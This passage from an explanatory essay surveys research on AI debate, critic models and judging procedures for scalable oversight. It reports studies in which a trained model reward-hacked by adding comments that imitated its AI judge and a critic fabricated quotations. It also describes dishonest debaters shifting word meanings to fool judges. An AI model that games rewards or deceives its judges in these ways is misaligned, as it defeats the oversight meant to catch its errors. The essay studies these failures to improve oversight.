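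| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped three of the five judges, mainly by stopping them from accepting wrong answers. The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. The three judges it helped treated the critic's objection as a claim to verify, while the other two often treated it as testimony and summarized it without testing it. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and letting the two sides answer each other added no measurable benefit.

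Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case of each kind. In one, a program was supposed to reject impossible requests but let some through. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs, produced a table of results that looked like a thorough check, and accepted the program. When a critic named a small input that the program should have rejected as impossible, the judge traced it and changed its verdict.

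In the other case, a program failed when its input was zero, and the critic said so. The judge again produced a table, but its row for zero relied on a special rule that the program didn't contain. The judge confidently rejected the critic's correct objection, which it could have confirmed by reading the code.

The two judges that got no benefit checked less when they had a critic, but their scores didn't fall. Their critics were also no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones. Five pairs of models are too few to show whether checking more would have been enough to improve these judges or whether they also needed a better critic.

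## How should judging procedures for AI oversight be designed?

The AI judges that did worse after a few fact-checks had misread some of the results and given weight to others that were irrelevant to the verdict. The designer of a judging procedure can try to prevent both mistakes through the rules for who chooses the checks, how the judge sees the results and what happens to an advocate who lies. Computer scientists have proved a lot about such procedures, but few researchers have tested them on people.

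### How few checks can be enough?

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) showed that one check can settle a large question if two debaters narrow it down first. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below a million, which is two too many. She must say how many lie in the lower half and how many in the upper half, and at least one figure must be wrong. Bob names a half with a wrong figure, Alice splits that half in two and gives a figure for each part, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

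Bob can find a mistake whenever Alice lies, and only then. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is also harder than refuting a lie in ordinary-language debates, but they say only experiments can show whether this holds for a given subject. In their own experiment, a program acting as judge had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time without debaters and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

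The 2018 proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes that assumption for a narrower range of problems. Its example is a long legal contract, in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. Under its rules, a person reads a fixed number of sentences however long the contract is, and the honest debater needs little more effort than doing the task properly would take. But the debaters must set out their reasoning in steps that a person could check, given enough time.

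Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, counted how much of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes down every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that is wrong. For about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits. Twenty give the location of the disputed step, and three give its result and two inputs. This proof again assumes all-powerful debaters.

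Debate also needs two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that this may be unrealistic. They prove that a judge can spot-check a single system if its conclusion would survive a small share of wrong answers. Suppose a conclusion would still hold with up to 5% of the supporting judgments wrong. If the conclusion is false, more than 5% of the judgments must be wrong, and 60 random checks will find at least one wrong judgment about 95% of the time. Spot-checking fails when the conclusion depends on every step being right.

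Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, apply similar reasoning to debate. In their example, an AI system defends an assumption in a social science paper by claiming that two-thirds of the published papers on the subject support it, when a bare majority would be enough. If most papers do not support it, the system must have misdescribed at least a quarter of those it counted as support. Checking one paper drawn at random from that group would reveal a misdescription at least 25% of the time, and checking ten would do so at least 94% of the time. If the system had claimed support from only 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn the conclusion, and the opponent could win by objecting that the argument is too sensitive.

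When some sub-claims matter more than others, the opponent samples those more often. The chance of exposing a lie falls quickly if each paper needs its own debate, and two levels of this kind cut it from 1 in 4 to 1 in 16. Li and colleagues prove that no other method can do much better without using some knowledge of how human judgments work.

Zhang and colleagues point out that such proofs define correctness by human judgment, so if people are wrong about a step, their answer still counts as true. They also describe a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and others in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

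### When the person checking makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues allow for human error by treating a person's conversation with an AI model as an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. Each round has two error rates. Let *q* be the chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the chance that the person does the check correctly. If every botched check counts as a pass, the chance that a false claim gets through one round is at most:

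- *p* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The person starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1/*p* after each passed check. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, they accept only when the score reaches 20. They reject the claim at the first failed check, or if they run out of rounds. A mistake can therefore lead them to reject a true claim, and each extra check adds another chance of a mistake.

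The table applies these rules to someone who does 98% of checks correctly, with a model that always supplies the right records.

| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Passes needed to accept | Guaranteed chance that a true claim is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 152 | 5% |
| 10% | 30 | 55% |
| 25% | 11 | 80% |
| 50% | 5 | 90% |

If a conference schedule violates one of its 50 requirements, checking one requirement at random has only a 2% chance of finding the clash. The organizer should therefore check all 50, and should look again at any apparent clash before rejecting the schedule. Zhang and colleagues' rule does not allow this second look. Random checks work much better when each check is likely to reveal any error. For example, a quick randomized test of whether two tables of numbers have been multiplied correctly catches a wrong answer at least half the time.

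The organizer may also want to follow up something suspicious. Zhang and colleagues allow this if each round has a fixed chance of being a random check, but only the random checks count towards the guarantee. They have not tested the method on people. In simulations with a second AI model as the verifier, the answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The method also needs a value for *q*, which cannot be calculated for a remark on the telephone.

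### Choosing a check and reporting the result

An advocate who picks what gets checked will pick something true, so in theory the judge should choose, or announce in advance what will count. Receivers in the two-card game did almost as well when the sender chose, but the claims in that game were only numbers. An opponent may choose better than the judge, because the opponent may know where the mistake is. If one of 20 claims is false, a single random check has a 5% chance of finding it, while a well-informed opponent will find it every time. Random checks are still useful when the opponent is mistaken or has its own reasons not to expose a flaw. A judge with two checks could let the opponent choose one and pick the other at random. No study appears to have compared these options with human judges.

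The experiments with news headlines give some support for marking each claim as confirmed, refuted or not checked. But a mark can appear to cover more than was checked. If "confirmed" appeared beside the tenant's inventory, it would be correct about the word "marked" but not about what the word referred to, so the mark should go on the quotation alone. Khan and colleagues' software marked quotations this way, but they did not test whether people judged worse without the marks.

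Another option is to have the judge write down how far confirming or refuting a claim would move the verdict before revealing whether the claim is true. This might have helped the smaller AI judge, which often changed its verdict after confirming something irrelevant. The written record would also help judges like Carbone's jurors, who misremembered their own earlier ratings. Some indirect evidence suggests that asking a question early can help. After rating how strong the missing arguments would be, Brenner and colleagues' students were much less biased towards the side they had read.

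However, people start revising their view of the evidence before they reach a verdict, so a judge who already favours one side may overrate its claims at this stage too. The question also takes time that the judge could spend on another check. Nobody appears to have tested the question on people deciding a dispute.

Penalties for false checkable claims have better support. A $1 fine made Boudreau and McCubbins's experts far more truthful, while the threat of a check without a fine did little. The size of the fine should depend on how often the judge checks. If a successful lie gains ten points, a caught one gains nothing and the judge checks one claim in ten, the fine must be at least 90 points to remove the expected gain from lying. But a fine that large may also lead honest advocates to leave out true claims that are hard to prove, because they or the judge might misread a document. Dishonest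 advocates can move their lies to matters nobody can check, as people negotiating over a used car did when they had authenticated data about the car.

### Questioning an earlier copy

*Writeup* describes a form of cross-examination that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed at OpenAI in late 2019. Their early debates about physics problems had few rules, and even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them often chose the wrong answer. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them. When debaters were made to focus on one claim at a time, it became clear that they could also change what a word meant.

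Suppose a debater argues that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), by saying that three are between 0 and 5 and two are between 5 and 10. Each statement is true if "between" includes both ends, but then the total counts 5 twice. If an opponent attacks one of the statements, the debater will defend it with whichever definition of "between" makes it true.

Under cross-examination, the opponent asks the question of a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate, before it knew which statement the opponent would attack. If the copy says that "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5, the second statement is false. If the copies give different answers, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Police question suspects separately for much the same reason. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time.

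Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples but did not report a measure of how much it helped. It is also hard to test with people, because a person can't be copied. One substitute is to replay the debate whenever someone gives an unexpected answer, but this depends on good faith. Another, which they had not tried, is to keep a debater's teammate outside the room and ask both the same question. UK AISI notes that later experiments with human debaters, such as Michael and colleagues', left out cross-examination, and lists testing it again with people as an open problem.

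Honest debaters may also answer a badly worded question inconsistently, and consistent answers can still mislead. Holland and colleagues based their example of hidden signals on a debate format that already included a cross-examiner.

### Word limits and debate training

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to make short statements so that a person could follow them. A length limit also stops an advocate from winning by volume alone, which is a real risk because answers with longer arguments gained slightly more votes in Parrish and colleagues' first study. But Barnes and colleagues, who limited each argument to 250 characters, found it very difficult to refer precisely to an unfamiliar idea in that space. Those two teams did not compare different limits with the same human judges.

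The best evidence for limits comes from AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model was trained to solve hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdict as its reward. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task properly. When the model worked alone, it learned to add comments to its solutions that looked as if the judge had written them. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions had such comments, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

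The researchers then trained the same model to play a critic as well, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution.

| What the reward depended on | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after hearing the critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between judging the solution alone and using the correct answers. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which is probably the more useful result because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

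In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented that, though Kenton and colleagues say the limits also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. Telling the critic to be honest had no lasting effect, because the reward still favoured attacking every solution. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic began to make up quotations from the solution. Software that compared quotations with the solution would have caught these fabrications.

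Kenton and colleagues discuss a 2026 study by Wells and others in which accuracy also rose with debate training, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think the two studies' results differed partly because Wells and others used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve. Both studies used mathematics problems without human judges, so neither shows what would happen with a human judge or with claims that have no answer key.

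### More judges, or no verdict

Several judges can vote, with more confident votes given more weight, although this weighting made very little difference in Carro and colleagues' study. UK AISI suggests also giving less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. To identify these raters, a developer needs some questions with known answers, which can come from outside the dispute.

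Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority to make a conclusion less sensitive to individual errors, but voting doesn't help when the judges share a mistake. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and a larger panel of them would have agreed just as firmly.

Letting judges abstain when in doubt should make their remaining verdicts more accurate, because judges in several of the debate experiments were right more often when they were confident. But a debater who expects to lose can try to get a draw by making the argument too confusing to follow, a problem Barnes and colleagues worried about. In Kenton and colleagues' early tests, debates that permitted draws did no better than training without a critic. Abstaining is probably safer when it counts against the side that ought to prove its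 case. Zhang and colleagues in effect do this by rejecting any claim whose debate runs out of rounds. No study of human judges in AI debates appears to have varied whether the judges could abstain.

### Explanations a person can check

A judge may get more out of a check if the AI system makes it easier to do. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI system's explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they help people verify its advice. In the paper's example, the system says that a maze has a way out. A person who sees only this answer must trust it or solve the maze, but if the system draws the route, the person can trace it in a few seconds. This check can only confirm the answer, because a route that runs into a wall doesn't show that the maze has no exit.

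Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier research, looking for cases where a person with AI advice did better than either the person or the AI system alone. In 24 of them, people could not use the AI's explanation to check its answer. The explanation usually showed which factors had influenced the system, such as a defendant's age in a prediction of reoffending. In 21 of these 24, people with AI advice did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other three they did, but they performed about as well when they saw only the system's answer and confidence. In all five comparisons with checkable explanations, people with AI advice did better than either alone.

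This neat pattern deserves some suspicion because Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves and could see the results. For instance, they classed the explanations in a study by Parrish and colleagues as uncheckable, although the judges could look up the quoted passages in the story. Still, the theory fits Kim and colleagues' finding that sources made people more discerning and explanations did not. If the theory is right, designers should have debaters point to a line of code or a page number and say less about how they reached their conclusion.

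### The deposit dispute

The adjudicator with one afternoon can use several of these ideas. Before opening any files, they write down what each result would mean. For example, genuine dates on the photographs might favour the landlord by four to one, and a genuine entry reading "marked" might favour the tenant by the same ratio.

Next, both parties answer written questions before seeing each other's replies. The adjudicator asks the landlord what "marked" referred to. If the landlord says knife scratches, the adjudicator can look for them in the photograph taken before the tenancy, where the worktop appears clean. If there are none, the landlord's explanation looks doubtful, although the photograph may be too blurred to show them or the scratches may have been made in the ten days before the tenant arrived. The purpose of cross-examination is to make the landlord commit to a meaning before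 knowing which one will be convenient.

The adjudicator then checks the file dates. A false date should count heavily against the landlord, but only after the landlord has had a chance to show that the camera's clock was wrong. A telephone bill could confirm that the call took place, in which case the adjudicator should write "call confirmed, admission not checked" in the notes.

If the photographs and the inventory are both confirmed, the two ratios cancel out and the odds are even again. The reported admission and the agent's promise should change the odds very little. A second adjudicator would know no more about what anyone said on the telephone. The adjudicator can't abstain, because somebody has to get the money, so there must be a rule for who wins a tie. If the landlord has to prove the damage, the tenant gets the deposit back.

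### A research claim

Suppose an AI system claims in a paper that a new training method halves the number of false answers a model gives, and that this is an important step towards making more capable models honest. The reviewer can rerun the experiment to check the first claim, but nobody can test whether the result is important.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task "crisp" if it has clear standards of success and "fuzzy" if it doesn't. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about future ones.

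The reviewer should work out what the test can show before running it. Suppose the reviewer gives the result a 30% chance of being important, and expects the test to succeed 95% of the time if it is important and 85% of the time if it is not. A success then raises the chance of importance only to 32%, while a failure lowers it to 12.5%. The test is therefore more useful for catching a bad paper than for recognizing an important one. A reviewer who hadn't done this calculation might see the test succeed and be impressed by the whole paper.

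A second AI system could argue, within a word limit, that the result is unimportant. Unlike with the landlord, the reviewer can question real copies of the first system. The reviewer could ask a copy that has not seen the objection what "more capable models" means, and whether the method should work on a model ten times larger. The first system could also break the judgment down, as Li and colleagues suggest, by claiming that two-thirds of earlier methods of this kind carried over to larger models. The reviewer could then check a random sample of those methods.

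That would turn part of the fuzzy question into a crisp one, but somebody still has to decide which methods are of this kind. The earlier results may also share a flaw, such as reliance on the same faulty test of honesty, in which case 40 successes would be little better evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine evidence that is related in this way.

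### What happens to claims nobody can check

The easiest procedure is to reward only what the reviewer confirmed. An AI system would then be rewarded for an experiment that runs, but not for judging soundly whether it was worth running. After enough training, the system would probably favor experiments that are easy to repeat, fill its papers with facts that are easy to confirm, and leave out warnings it couldn't prove. The research as a whole could then be useless even if every paper passed its checks. No experiment appears to have measured this effect directly.

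Rewarding the uncheckable part for sounding convincing has the opposite fault. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval shifts a system's errors toward those that reviewers are least likely to catch. A reviewer who gives marks for importance may get papers that sound very important, whether or not they are.

A developer could pay experts to examine a small random sample of these judgments at length, and reward the system based only on that sample. Since the system could not predict which judgments would be sampled, the reward would encourage it to be careful with all of them. This is expensive, and it fails wherever the experts make the same mistakes as everyone else. Developers could also wait to see which results turn out to matter, but they may not find out until years after training ends. Bowkis and colleagues add that for some safety questions this could be too late,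 because developers would discover a mistake only by releasing a dangerous system.
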